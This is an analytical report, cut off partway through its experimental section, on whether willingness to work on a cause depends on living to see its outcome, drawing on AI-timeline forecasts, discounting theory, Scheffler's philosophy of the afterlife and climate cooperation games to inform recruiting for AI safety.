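# Does motivation to work on a cause depend on seeing its outcome in one's lifetime? Evidence and implications for recruiting to AI safety

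## What the question is, and why people in AI safety ask it

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Some people who do this work say they would do something else if they thought such systems were a long way off. In 2019, Buck Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, and split his time about equally between research and recruitment. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question session scheduled for 19 November 2019, he wrote that he would probably not be working on AI safety if he gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) less than a 30% chance of arriving within 50 years.

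Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the work people do, though definitions vary. An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some level, such as AGI. Useful timelines give probabilities across a range of years rather than a single year. People with short timelines expect AI to reach that level within about ten years, while those with long timelines expect it to take at least several decades.

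His remark matters to anyone who recruits for the field. If most people will only give a career to something when they expect to be alive for the outcome, AI safety can recruit only among people who expect AGI within a few decades, and recruiters need to convince people that AGI is near before they try anything else. If most people are not like that, recruiters who lead with timelines may be missing good candidates who think AGI is far away. Recruiters have long led with timelines. *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, an earlier appeal for recruits, relies on the claims that readers' timelines should be shorter than they were two years before and that anyone who was waiting for concrete events before worrying had waited long enough.

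### What Shlegeris wrote

A reader asked Shlegeris what evidence would persuade him that further work on AI safety was unnecessary. He instead answered a question he found easier, which was what would persuade him that the work had low value compared to other things. He described five situations that would. Someone might already have built superintelligence. Researchers might have a clear plan for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) that works even for superintelligent systems. AIs might have become better than humans at safety research. The world might be on course to do enough of the work without any special effort. Or something else might transform the world before AGI did, such as a global catastrophe or whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer).

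The 30% figure belongs to the last of these situations. He gave it as an example of what would convince him that some other upheaval would come first, and he also said that a big slowdown in machine learning would be a strong argument for longer timelines.

The figure surprised the reader. Shlegeris answered that a lot of effective altruists in AI safety feel much as he does (effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good). He explained that he expected the world to change radically over the next 100 years, and he wanted to work on "the radical change that's going to matter first". His claim about other effective altruists was only an impression, and he had begun his answer by warning that many of his beliefs on the subject differed substantially from those of his coworkers, so it is weak evidence about MIRI itself. A 2026 survey of AI safety leaders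 is better evidence of what the field believes about dates.

A follow-up commenter was surprised by this too. The commenter could think of few technologies likely to change the world radically within a century, perhaps only bioengineering and nanotechnology, and expected even those to develop slowly without heavy use of AI. The commenter supposed that Shlegeris's belief in other upheavals largely explained his 30% threshold, and Shlegeris agreed.

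His estimate was well above that threshold at the time. Two months later, on 19 January 2020, he gave a talk to the Stanford Effective Altruism club. In the edited transcript, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), he put the chance of AGI within 50 years at about 70%, adding that this was how he felt that day. He also tried a much cruder method, Laplace's law of succession, which treats every year of AI research as a draw from an urn with an unknown share of winning balls. After *n* losing draws, the chance that the next one wins is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 60 years without AGI, the chance for the following year is 1 in 62. For the following 50 years together, Shlegeris got around 40% (the exact figure is 45%), which would still have been high enough to keep him in the field.

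### Two explanations for the same remark

The threshold can be read as a claim about motivation, that people are much less willing to work on a cause if they expect its outcome after their own death. This report calls that claim the lifetime hypothesis. It differs from the priority argument, which holds that nearer problems deserve work first for reasons unrelated to how long the worker will live.

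What Shlegeris wrote fits the priority argument at least as well, and arguably better. The exchange is about the order of events, and his own death does not come up. In the Stanford talk, he called something a "big deal" if it makes no sense to have concrete plans for after it, just as most five-year plans would be silly if aliens were going to invade next year. He said that if AGI is 500 years away and whole brain emulation is 20 years away, then obviously nobody should be working on AI safety. Someone could accept that argument even if they expected to live for a thousand years.

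This argument does not hold if no other upheaval is coming. In that case AGI is the next big deal even if it is 90 years off, and the order of events gives no reason to drop it. In the question session, Shlegeris said he might not have thought enough about the possibility that he was biased towards sensational views and that the world of 2119 would look much like the present one. But his talk also gave a second reason, which covers this case. Even if the next century brought nothing but slightly different iPhones, he said, he would find it very hard to do research with a good effect more than 50 years later, and harder still to affect one particular event at that distance. If he learned that AGI was certainly not coming within 50 years, he would "really rethink" his life plans. This is again a claim about what research can achieve, and someone with no interest in living to see AGI could make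 it.

We cannot tell from the number alone why Shlegeris chose a 50-year window. He told his Stanford audience that he had been 15 around ten years earlier, so he was about 25 and would be about 75 when the window closed. He could have arrived at nearly the same cutoff because research rarely has effects beyond 50 years or because he wanted to be there to see the outcome. Our only evidence for which it was is the reasons he gave, and people are not always right about their own reasons. Somebody who badly wanted to witness the outcome might well find the priority argument unusually persuasive.

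Other people's cases could distinguish the lifetime hypothesis from the priority argument better than his can. If the lifetime hypothesis is right, the cutoff should depend on age. A 60-year-old should lose interest in anything more than about 25 years away, while a 20-year-old should stay interested in things up to 60 years away. Under the priority argument, they both have the same cutoff. The two explanations also differ for someone who has five years to live and expects AGI in ten. She should lose interest in AI safety if the lifetime hypothesis is right, but under the priority argument she has as much reason to work on it as her healthy colleagues, for as long as she can work.

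### Four things that a date changes

These cases are artificial because they hold everything fixed except the worker's lifespan. In real life, a change of date brings several other changes. In *I wanted to make the future good, not save it*, the French tech worker aelerinya describes one of them. aelerinya had worked in crypto out of hope for a transhumanist future in which humanity would end death and spread through the galaxy. That would take a long time, and delays were acceptable. Then aelerinya became convinced that AGI could come soon and destroy everyone and everything the writer cared about, and moved to AI safety, which meant much more work and fear.

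This is one person's account, but it fits poorly with a strong form of the lifetime hypothesis. aelerinya worked toward the earlier goals, at a comfortable pace, even though they were very distant. The near date seems to have changed which cause the writer chose and how much they were ready to sacrifice for it. At least four features of the near date could explain this change, and it is hard to tell which one did.

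One question is whether I will be affected. If AGI arrives in ten years, my life and my friends' lives are at stake, but if it arrives in 2150, none of us will be here. A personal stake can also extend beyond one's own lifetime, as it does for a parent whose small children may be alive in the 2090s.

The date of an outcome also affects whether I will live to see it. Seeing it is separate from being affected by it. An astronomer, for example, may badly want to see pictures from a distant probe even if they will make no practical difference to anyone's life. Someone who sees the outcome learns whether the work succeeded, and perhaps gets some credit for it. aelerinya mentions something like this, liking the prospect of getting "to see the end times" and possibly of living forever afterwards. The lifetime hypothesis draws on both being affected by the outcome and seeing it.

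The priority argument concerns a different question, whether a person's work can arrive in time to be useful. Work can be less useful whether AGI is near or far. If AGI is a year away, a student starting a doctorate will finish too late. If it is 80 years away, the work may be obsolete before anyone needs it, or later researchers who know what the systems look like may do it better. In the Stanford talk, Shlegeris guessed that many safety researchers think research done in the year someone builds AGI is worth five or ten times as much as research done now. He could think of only one case of people preparing for a technical problem 20 years ahead, which was encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and he suspected that the cryptographers worked on it mostly because they enjoyed the puzzle.

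He still thought early work was worthwhile, mainly because of an analogy with computer security. Engineers who want an operating system with no security holes do far better if they plan for security from the start than if they try to add it at the end. If alignment is similar, a distant date makes present work less valuable but not worthless. Whatever they believe about motivation, recruiters have to estimate how much less valuable it is, because that determines where a new person's work does the most good.

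The last effect is on how likely the event seems. People who say that AGI is a century away often mean something closer to "I doubt it will happen". When such a person declines to work on AI safety, the reason may be entirely that doubt rather than the length of the wait. This is easy to miss because people usually express a date and a probability in the same sentence.

### How far forecasts differ

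In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

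Multiplying the experts' figures together gives about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. That is twice Shlegeris's threshold, and 2065 is more than ten years before his 50-year window ends (counting from 2026). Most people starting their careers now will still be working in 2065. Someone who is 25 in 2026 will be 49 in 2050 and 64 in 2065, while someone who is 60 will be 84 and then 99.

Even the later forecasts of AGI are not very late. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of long timelines, and his median year for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Forethought credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with the observation that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years and "long" ones meant no sign of AGI in the next 30. So for a young recruit, the forecasters who now disagree most loudly about dates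 are mostly disagreeing about when in the recruit's life AGI will arrive. The lifetime hypothesis makes a practical difference mainly for older recruits, and for the many people outside the field who expect AGI in a century or never.

### What would count as evidence

Career choices would be the best evidence. A career takes years and people give up other things for it, so they have some reason to act on what they really care about. The next best evidence is money and effort, such as donations or volunteer hours. These require less commitment, but they are easier to measure, and researchers can sometimes study them in experiments. Stated attitudes are the weakest evidence, because people can easily say in a survey that they care about the year 2150, and almost as easily say that they would quit if the forecasts changed.

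In each case the expected date has to vary while the likelihood of the event and the usefulness of the work stay roughly the same. Otherwise a finding that people prefer near causes would support the priority argument equally well. Surveys of people already in AI safety also have a selection effect, which is a pattern in a group that comes from who joined it rather than from changes in its members. If AI safety workers turn out to have short timelines, that may be because people with long timelines went elsewhere, and the surveys would not show why they did.

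By this standard Shlegeris's remark is weak evidence, since it is one person's statement about what he would do in a hypothetical situation. In the same session he also described a real career choice. Asked why good people turn away from alignment research, he said the most common reason was that they chose another important cause. He then told four anonymous stories of talented people who had chosen neither alignment research nor another such cause. One already had a comfortable, highly paid job, another did not want to leave a PhD, and a third was unsure about effective altruism's more unusual beliefs. The fourth thought AGI was rather unlikely within 30 years, so AI safety did not feel very urgent, and turned down the chance to work at MIRI. But this person had also found another job that seemed likely to be fun, thought MIRI was a worse fit for skills built up over years, and might return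 to work on existential risk after a few years.

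## Theories of why distant outcomes should, or should not, move us

One of the people in Shlegeris's stories felt little urgency about AI safety because AGI seemed unlikely within 30 years. The simplest theory of why is discounting, which means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. Discounting depends on the delay, whether or not the person will live to see the outcome. Other theories give death a large role but disagree about whether it weakens or strengthens people's interest in what comes afterwards.

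### Discounting

Economists usually discount at a constant rate, like compound interest in reverse. Suppose an outcome would be worth *A* to someone if it happened today. If it happens after *D* years and the person discounts at a yearly rate *r*, its value now is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *r*)ᴰ

Under exponential discounting at 3% a year, an outcome 10 years away keeps about 74% of its value, and one 50 years away keeps about 23%.

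When psychologists watch people choose between rewards at different dates, another curve tends to fit better, as Steel and König report in *Integrating Theories of Motivation* (2006). In its simplest form this hyperbolic curve is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures how sensitive the person is to delay. With *k* = 0.05, an outcome 10 years away keeps 1/1.5 of its value, or about 67%, and an outcome 50 years away keeps 1/3.5, or about 29%. The hyperbolic curve falls faster at first and then flattens out. At 100 years it still leaves about 17%, while the exponential curve leaves 5%.

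Hyperbolic discounting can make people switch goals as time passes, which matters to anyone who hopes to keep them in a field for decades. Suppose one goal is worth 100 and is 50 years away, and another is worth 50 and is 20 years away. On the hyperbolic curve, the larger goal is worth about 29 today and the smaller one 25, so the person chooses the larger. Twenty years later, the smaller goal has arrived and is worth its full 50, but the larger one is 30 years away and worth 40, so the person switches. Steel and König give the everyday example of an employee who means to save a bonus but spends it when it comes. Someone who discounts at a constant rate never switches like this, because the ratio between the two goals' values stays the same.

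Neither curve drops at death. A 60-year-old who will die at 85 would live to see an outcome 24 years away but not one 26 years away. Between the two, the weight falls from 49% to 46% on the exponential curve and from 45% to 43% on the hyperbolic curve. The fall would be the same for anyone on that curve, because neither formula includes age. If discounting alone explained motivation, people would lose interest gradually as the date moved away, with no special drop at the year of their own death, and a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same discount rate would care equally about AGI in 2076.

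Impatience is only one reason for discounting. *The psychology of time, climate change, and human behavior*, a review chapter by Voşki, quotes a distinction from the economist Shane Frederick and colleagues. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and reserve "time preference" for wanting the benefit sooner rather than later. If there were a 3% chance each year that some other upheaval would make AI safety work irrelevant, the chance that the work still mattered would be about 74% after 10 years and 22% after 50. A person with no impatience who discounted for this risk would therefore arrive at almost exactly the exponential figures. Shlegeris's argument about which radical change comes first amounts to a discount rate of this kind, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether a person is impatient or accepts the priority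 argument.

### Delay is only one part of motivation

Steel and König combined the hyperbolic curve with older theories of how people weigh probabilities, gains, losses and needs. They called the result temporal motivation theory. In its simple form,

motivation = (expectancy × value) / (1 + impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that acting will bring about the outcome. This belief can be wrong, and people tend to overestimate small probabilities. Value is how much satisfaction the person expects from the outcome, which depends on their needs as well as the outcome itself (a hungry person values a meal more). Delay is the time until the outcome arrives. Impulsiveness is the person's sensitivity to that delay, and corresponds to *k* above. The original formula has a constant in place of the 1, to keep motivation from becoming infinite when there is no delay.

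As a made-up example, suppose the value is 100 and impulsiveness is 0.05. Ana expects AGI in 50 years and thinks there is a 10% chance that her work will help, so her motivation is 10/3.5, or about 2.9. Ben expects AGI in 10 years but puts his chance of helping at 2%, so his motivation is 2/1.5, or about 1.3. Ana is more than twice as motivated even though she expects to wait five times as long. In this example, shortening the wait from 50 years to 10 multiplies anyone's motivation by 2.3. People's estimates of the chance that safety research can work at all probably differ by a much larger factor.

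In the full version of the theory, people add up all the outcomes they expect from an action, counting gains and losses separately. The distant goal therefore does not have to supply all of their motivation. If Ana also has a 60% chance of publishing a paper next year, and publication is worth 10 to her, that adds 5.7 to her motivation, about twice what she gets from the distant goal. She could spend 40 years on a problem she will never see solved and still get most of her daily motivation from papers and colleagues.

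Whether an outcome is a gain or a loss may matter too, because AI safety is mostly about preventing a loss. Older research suggested that the urge to avoid something rises more steeply with nearness than the urge to reach something. Steel and König also cite a more recent review suggesting the opposite, that people discount losses less steeply than gains. If the later review is right, a distant disaster should keep more of its motivating force than an equally distant gain, but Steel and König considered the question unsettled.

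I would not rely too heavily on the formula for outcomes 50 years away. Steel and König explain it mainly through procrastination, and *Only a matter of time* (Janson, 2024) tested it on university students preparing for an exam they would normally be alive to sit. For an outcome after death, the formula's prediction depends on what "value" means. If it means the satisfaction a person will feel when the outcome arrives, it is zero for anything they will not live to see, and the lifetime hypothesis follows. If people can value an outcome now without expecting to enjoy it later, their death need not change the calculation.

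### If only one's own survival counts

The purely self-interested version is easy to calculate. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies the death rates of 2023 to 100,000 births of each sex. Of the men, 98,458 reach 22 and 92,369 reach 47, so a 22-year-old man has a 92,369/98,458, or 93.8%, chance of being alive in 25 years. The other figures here are calculated the same way.

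| Chance of being alive | In 10 years | In 25 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 22 | 98.3% | 93.8% | 69.6% |
| Woman aged 22 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 80.6% |
| Man aged 62 | 83.0% | 35.0% | about 0% |
| Woman aged 62 | 88.9% | 47.0% | about 0% |

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AGI close to 2051, 25 years from 2026. If people cared about AGI only in proportion to their chance of being alive then, a 22-year-old man would care 2.7 times as much as a 62-year-old man, and a 22-year-old woman about twice as much as a 62-year-old woman. We should then expect recruits to be mostly young.

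But we should expect that anyway. Most people who start any career are young, and a 62-year-old has few working years left in which to use new training, whatever her motives. A better test is what happens when the date moves. If AGI goes from 10 years away to 25, the younger man's chance of seeing it falls by less than a twentieth, and the older man's falls by more than half. So on the self-interested view, forecasts should matter much more to older recruits than to younger ones. (The exact percentages are rough. The table covers the whole population and holds death rates at their 2023 level, so anyone who expects medicine to improve should raise them.)

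A bigger problem with the self-interested view is that it cannot justify the career for anyone. Suppose one person's whole career lowers the chance that AI kills everybody in 25 years by one in a million. A 22-year-old man has a 93.8% chance of still being alive then, with about 32 more years to expect if he is. His expected gain is about 16 minutes of life. For the 62-year-old man it is about one minute. Even if the effect were a hundred times larger, the young man would gain little more than a day, which is too little to justify giving up a better-paid job.

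So if the lifetime hypothesis is true, the reason is plausibly that a danger within people's own lifetimes feels different to them. The reason is unlikely to be that they have calculated what is good for them.

### What distance does to thinking

In their construal level theory, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people picture remote things abstractly and near things in concrete detail. Psychological distance, meaning how remote something feels, has four dimensions in the theory: time, place, social closeness and likelihood.

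In the case of AI, someone who thinks about 2090 may think about protecting civilisation, while someone who thinks about 2029 thinks about which organisation is hiring and whether to leave a PhD unfinished. Thinking about 2090 leaves out most of the obstacles and most of what a person needs to know to start. A distant cause might therefore attract plenty of agreement but few applications, and a near one might put people off because its difficulties are easy to see.

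In construal level theory, a later date changes what people think about, which may make them either more or less willing to act, whereas discounting always gives later outcomes less weight. Someone who cares most about the purpose of the work may even find it easier to commit when the details are far off. For climate change, at least, Voşki finds the evidence mixed, since some people act although the problem feels remote and others do nothing although it feels close.

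People also tend to associate the four dimensions with one another. An event in 2090 may feel less likely and more like somebody else's problem just because it is far off in time. That may be why people so often express doubt by naming a distant date. The association also makes the lifetime hypothesis hard to test, because an experimenter who changes only the date may also change how likely the outcome seems.

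Voşki also cites research suggesting that people on average struggle to imagine the future more than 10 to 20 years ahead. If so, a 22-year-old will probably live about 40 years beyond the period she can easily imagine. AGI in 2060 and AGI in 2160 may seem equally hazy to her, even though she will probably live to see the first. A 62-year-old may have only about 20 years left to live, so if he were less interested in distant outcomes, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was his lifespan or the limits of his imagination.

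### Death as a reason to care

The prospect of death could also increase people's interest in outcomes they won't live to see, through the legacy motive, which is the wish to leave something good behind and be remembered for it. The psychologist Erik Erikson argued in 1950 that people develop a deeper concern for the generations after them, especially later in life. He called this concern generativity and thought it came partly from wanting to leave a lasting legacy.

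In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, the philosopher Roman Altshuler proposes that people take up projects others can continue because they know they will die and that one lifetime is too short for most of what they want to get done. He sees such projects as adaptations to mortality, so a being that lived forever might not need others to continue its work.

Altshuler adds that most people want to leave traces of themselves. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that others had to be able to recognise the trace as one's own doing. Altshuler is less sure about this and thinks it matters more that the trace expresses who the person was, since people seem to care more about having descendants than about everyone knowing whose descendants they are. He also draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who came to think of survival as a matter of degree. Parfit's death seemed less bad to him when he considered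 that there would still be memories of his life, thoughts influenced by his own, and things people did because of his advice.

If the legacy motive is strong, it reverses the predictions from the life table. Older people have more reason to think about what they will leave behind, and results that arrive after their death matter no less to them, since a legacy begins at death. A 62-year-old professor might then be easier to interest in AGI arriving in 2075 than a 22-year-old who has not yet thought about dying. Experiments on legacy have tested parts of this argument.

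How well the motive suits AI safety depends on whether a person wants recognition. If researchers succeed, no catastrophe happens, and it may never be clear who prevented one, or whether there was one to prevent. That will disappoint people who want to be remembered by name, but someone like Altshuler's typical mortal, who wants their life to have shaped what comes next, can be satisfied without the credit. Both kinds of people need others to exist after them to get what they want.

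### Scheffler's two disasters

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argued that nearly everyone, including people who never think about their legacy, needs other human beings to live on after their own death. He calls this survival of others the "afterlife".

Samuel Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He thinks few people would say this doesn't matter because they won't be around for it. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences.

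Scheffler next asks which activities would still seem worth doing. His main example is cancer research, which would seem less worthwhile in the doomsday scenario because the asteroid would probably arrive before a cure, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly. The same reasoning applies to much other science, political activism and institution-building. Artists and scholars might also lose motivation, because they work for a real or imagined audience that is about to disappear. People would probably be less keen to have children. Comfort and pleasure would keep the most appeal, though Scheffler wonders what would still be comforting.

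Scheffler agrees that it is unsurprising for people to abandon a goal once they know it is impossible. He is surprised by the ordinary case, in which today's cancer researchers keep working "cheerfully" even though they know the main payoff will probably come after they are dead. Their own deaths do not spoil the project, although it would be spoiled if everyone else died.

The asteroid also kills everybody the listener loves, and grief for them could explain the whole reaction. To rule out that explanation, Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, set in 2021, when no birth has been recorded for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, and humanity ends when the last generation grows old. James imagines people so apathetic that the government has to open "national porn shops" to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler's argument needs only the assumption,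 which he calls the afterlife conjecture, that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring much about them.

He concludes from this that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and nobody treats this as an emergency or gives up cancer research over it. The infertile world differs only in that no new people come into existence, yet that is a catastrophe.

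Scheffler considers two ways to explain away the collapse of morale in the infertile world. The first is that people there are in shock, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas everyone grows up expecting to die. He doubts that this is enough, and thinks that people raised knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. The second is that the last generation fears having nobody to look after it in old age. If so, a supply of good robot nurses should restore everyone's spirits, which he finds implausible.

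Since humanity will certainly end some day, Scheffler also has to explain why people are not already in despair. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will someday break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after them, though not forever, and he admits he isn't sure there is a reason for this. So motivation seems to have a time horizon here too, but one well beyond the worker's death.

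Scheffler's cancer researcher is a good counterexample to the strong form of the lifetime hypothesis, that people will not give a career to anything they won't live to see. But Scheffler did not survey cancer researchers, and he says he speaks only for people who share his attitudes. Real cancer researchers also have a salary, interesting problems and partial successes, such as a drug that gives patients another year. Someone working towards safe AGI in 2090 may get fewer of these along the way. Many people who study tumours may also simply enjoy the puzzle, like Shlegeris's cryptographers.

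Scheffler also distinguishes the claim that people are more motivated to save humanity than to save themselves from the claim that their peace of mind depends more on humanity's survival than on their own. His argument mainly supports the second. He thinks that he and many others would choose to die sooner rather than live on as the only person left on earth, but he attributes this largely to how worthless a solitary life would be. A person can therefore need humanity to survive and still do nothing to help it survive.

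### Objections to Scheffler

Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that the comparison between ourselves and future people is a fallacy. In the infertile world, everybody now alive will die and nobody will replace them. People find the combination catastrophic, but this does not show which half they mind more. Hiller compares this to a traveller crossing a desert with no water, carrying a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. The traveller can survive losing either fruit, but not both, so how much each seems to be worth depends on which is lost first. Suppose having both is worth 110, having either alone 100, and having neither 0. If the apples are lost first, they seem to be worth 10 and the oranges 100. If the oranges are lost first, these values are reversed.

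To find out whether we value our own survival more than future generations, we would have to ask instead whether people would give up all future generations to live indefinitely themselves. Hiller suspects that many would. He also notes that people's treatment of the climate suggests they heavily discount future generations, regardless of how they say they would react to an imaginary asteroid.

I think the apples-and-oranges objection succeeds against the claim that future strangers matter *more* to us than our own survival, but the question of careers doesn't depend on that claim. A recruit can't choose between personal immortality and the future of humanity. She is going to die, and what matters is whether she can still care enough about later events to work on them. Hiller considers a similar reply and answers that Scheffler was after our deepest values, and that at that level we may care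 much less about the future. That is a fair answer in a debate about deepest values, but people who know they will die still work on things that will outlast them. Hiller's evidence about the climate is more troubling here, because it concerns how much people will actually sacrifice.

Altshuler accepts the conjecture but raises a related objection to comparing our own deaths with the asteroid. The objection is that our deaths do not upset our projects because we chose those projects knowing roughly how long we had. A fair comparison with the asteroid would be an immortal who suddenly discovers that she is going to die, and she might well find her projects ruined. People who learn that they have little time left often do drop what they were doing. The cancer researcher can accept dying before the cure because she chose work that others can take over. She might never have started a project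 that needed 90 years and that only she could finish.

Another criticism is that people in Scheffler's infertility scenario could come to value other things and still lead meaningful lives. A mathematician, for example, might find it worthwhile to think about a problem that nobody will have time to solve. The scenario may disturb us for a more particular reason, such as the loneliness of the last few people alive. The philosopher Susan Wolf, in her published response to Scheffler, also argued that people could still find value in their lives and that this value would motivate them.

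Scheffler can concede most of this, because his conjecture covers many activities but not all, and he himself says that friendship and relief from severe pain would still matter. For the less obvious cases, Altshuler replies that someone can believe philosophy is valuable without being motivated to write more of it. He imagines Harry Frankfurt, a critic of the conjecture, alone on an island with quill and scroll, certain that the sea will swallow everything soon after his death, and asks whether Frankfurt would still write his response to Scheffler. In any case, the critics' counterexamples are activities whose rewards come soon, which excludes cancer research and AI safety in so far as they aim at a distant outcome.

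In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman asks how people ought to react, rather than how they would. He distinguishes projects that aim to help people who already exist from projects that aim to help people who do not exist yet. In one example, an artist named Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. If she learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, Timmerman thinks she should not consider the sculpture worth less, because the same people will see it and enjoy it just as much.

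Timmerman argues that most jobs are more like the sculpture than like cancer research. People who lost their projects could find others. An infertile world would need more therapists, and people would no longer have to save resources for their descendants. Above all, many living people would still need help. A cancer researcher whom colleagues could easily replace might do more good by fighting global poverty, where donors and volunteers are scarcer. Timmerman concludes that the end of humanity need not make most people's lives worse overall, provided they have many years left and society does not collapse.

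The best reply on Scheffler's behalf is that this argument is about what people should do, and people may still be miserable even if they should cheer up. Timmerman acknowledges that many might not take up the new projects. He also agrees with Scheffler that the cancer researcher would have far less reason to stay in cancer research, which is the point that matters most for recruiting. They disagree about what would happen to her afterwards.

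### Long projects and a lost future

On the self-interested view, a 50-year-old who expects AGI in 2090 has almost no reason to work on AI safety. If she discounts distant outcomes, she has a weaker reason but still has one. If Scheffler is even roughly right, she can have the same kind of motive as the cancer researcher, as long as she believes that others will continue the work and that people will be there to benefit. A recruiter who rules her out because of her timeline would be assuming that the lifetime hypothesis is true. The argument does not show how many people like her there are, or how many would leave a good job to work on an outcome they expect in 2090.

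The same reasoning is less encouraging about people who are sure that the end is near. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone within ten years is in something like the doomsday scenario, except that they will be among the dead. Medical research, saving for a pension and perhaps having children may all seem pointless to them. Whether AI safety work seems pointless too depends on whether they think anyone can still prevent the disaster. AI, unlike the asteroid in the scenario, is not unstoppable by stipulation, and someone who believes that extinction is likely but avoidable could have an unusually strong motive to work on preventing it, since so much else they care about depends on avoiding it. Scheffler makes the same point about climate change and nuclear proliferation, and calls it good fortune that humanity's survival, unlike our own, is partly in our hands.

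Certainty removes this motive, even when the outcome is near. Steel and König's formula multiplies everything else by expectancy. With the same made-up numbers as before, someone who expects AGI in 10 years and thinks his work has a 0.1% chance of helping has a motivation of about 0.07, compared with 2.9 for Ana, who has a 50-year wait and a 10% chance. If he lost all hope, Timmerman's advice to the cancer researcher would also apply to him, and he would do better to spend the ten years helping people who are alive now.

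## Experiments on paying now for benefits that come after us

Scheffler relied on how people imagine they would feel if nobody came after them, and Hiller replied that people don't act as if they cared very much. Experimenters can test this on a small scale by giving participants money, letting them spend part of it on a benefit that comes later or goes to someone else, and measuring how much they give up.

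### The climate game

In 1995 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the generation that has to pay for climate protection is not the one that will benefit from it. In 2013 Jennifer Jacquet, Manfred Milinski and four colleagues published a study that turned this problem into a game for groups of six. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) describes the rules. Each player starts with €40. In each of ten rounds, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account, and they keep whatever they don't contribute. The money in the account goes to a climate advertising campaign. If the group contributes €120 by the end, an average of €2 per player per round, it has symbolically averted dangerous climate change and each player earns another €45. If it falls short, the players have a 90% chance of losing this €45.

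The researchers varied what happened to the €45. Some groups would get it in cash the next day and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the researchers would use it to plant oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide over their lifetime and provide timber for future generations.

Seven of the ten groups promised cash the next day reached the target, and so did four of the ten promised cash after seven weeks. None of the eleven groups playing for trees reached it.

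The trees differed from the cash in more than timing, so these results may not show that interest falls steadily as the benefit moves further away. The players received the cash themselves, while the trees would mostly help other people. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, the benefit of the trees was also spread over far more people. The Long Now Foundation adds that it came in a different "currency" from the cash.

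These changes matter a lot to a selfish player, who gains from the group's cooperation if the reward is cash but loses if it is trees. If all six players pay €20 and the reward is cash, each goes home with €65. If nobody pays, each has €40 and a one in ten chance of another €45, which is worth €44.50 on average. If the reward is trees, each player goes home with €20 if everyone pays and €40 if nobody does. The tree groups might have done just as badly if the researchers had offered to give the €45 to strangers the next morning. Jacquet and colleagues didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the delay.

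Only the comparison between cash the next day and cash after seven weeks isolates time. But with ten groups in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap of seven to four or larger more than a third of the time.

The failure of all eleven tree groups also makes their players sound more selfish than they were. They paid in €57 per group on average, or €9.50 each, which was almost a quarter of their money. One group reached €116, so a single extra payment of €4 would have met the target. (Some players may have been paying for the advertising campaign rather than the trees.)

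An immediate personal loss does not guarantee cooperation either. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a newer game from Milinski's group in which even repeated climate damage did not reliably make groups contribute more.

### The same game with messages about legacy

Hurlstone, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, repeated the experiment with 180 people at the University of Western Australia. They dropped the seven-week delay and added a condition in which groups played for trees but also read three messages meant to arouse the legacy motive. Each message was about 250 words long, and players read one before each of rounds 1, 4 and 7. One reminded them that they would die and that their "footprints" would remain. Another described how powerless future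 generations are, and the third described the Allied soldiers of the Second World War, who fought for a peace the players had inherited.

| Reward for reaching the target | Jacquet and colleagues: successful groups | Average paid in | Hurlstone and colleagues: successful groups | Average paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 | 9 of 10 | $116.80 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 | not tested | not tested |
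| Trees | 0 of 11 | €57 | 2 of 10 | $77.20 |
| Trees, with legacy messages | not tested | not tested | 7 of 10 | $105.20 |

Across both experiments, 16 of 20 groups succeeded when they played for cash paid the next day, but only 2 of 21 did when they played for trees without messages, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that the messages helped is much weaker. Seven of the ten groups with messages succeeded, compared with two of the ten without. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated a 3.3% probability that chance would produce a difference this large. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives 7%.

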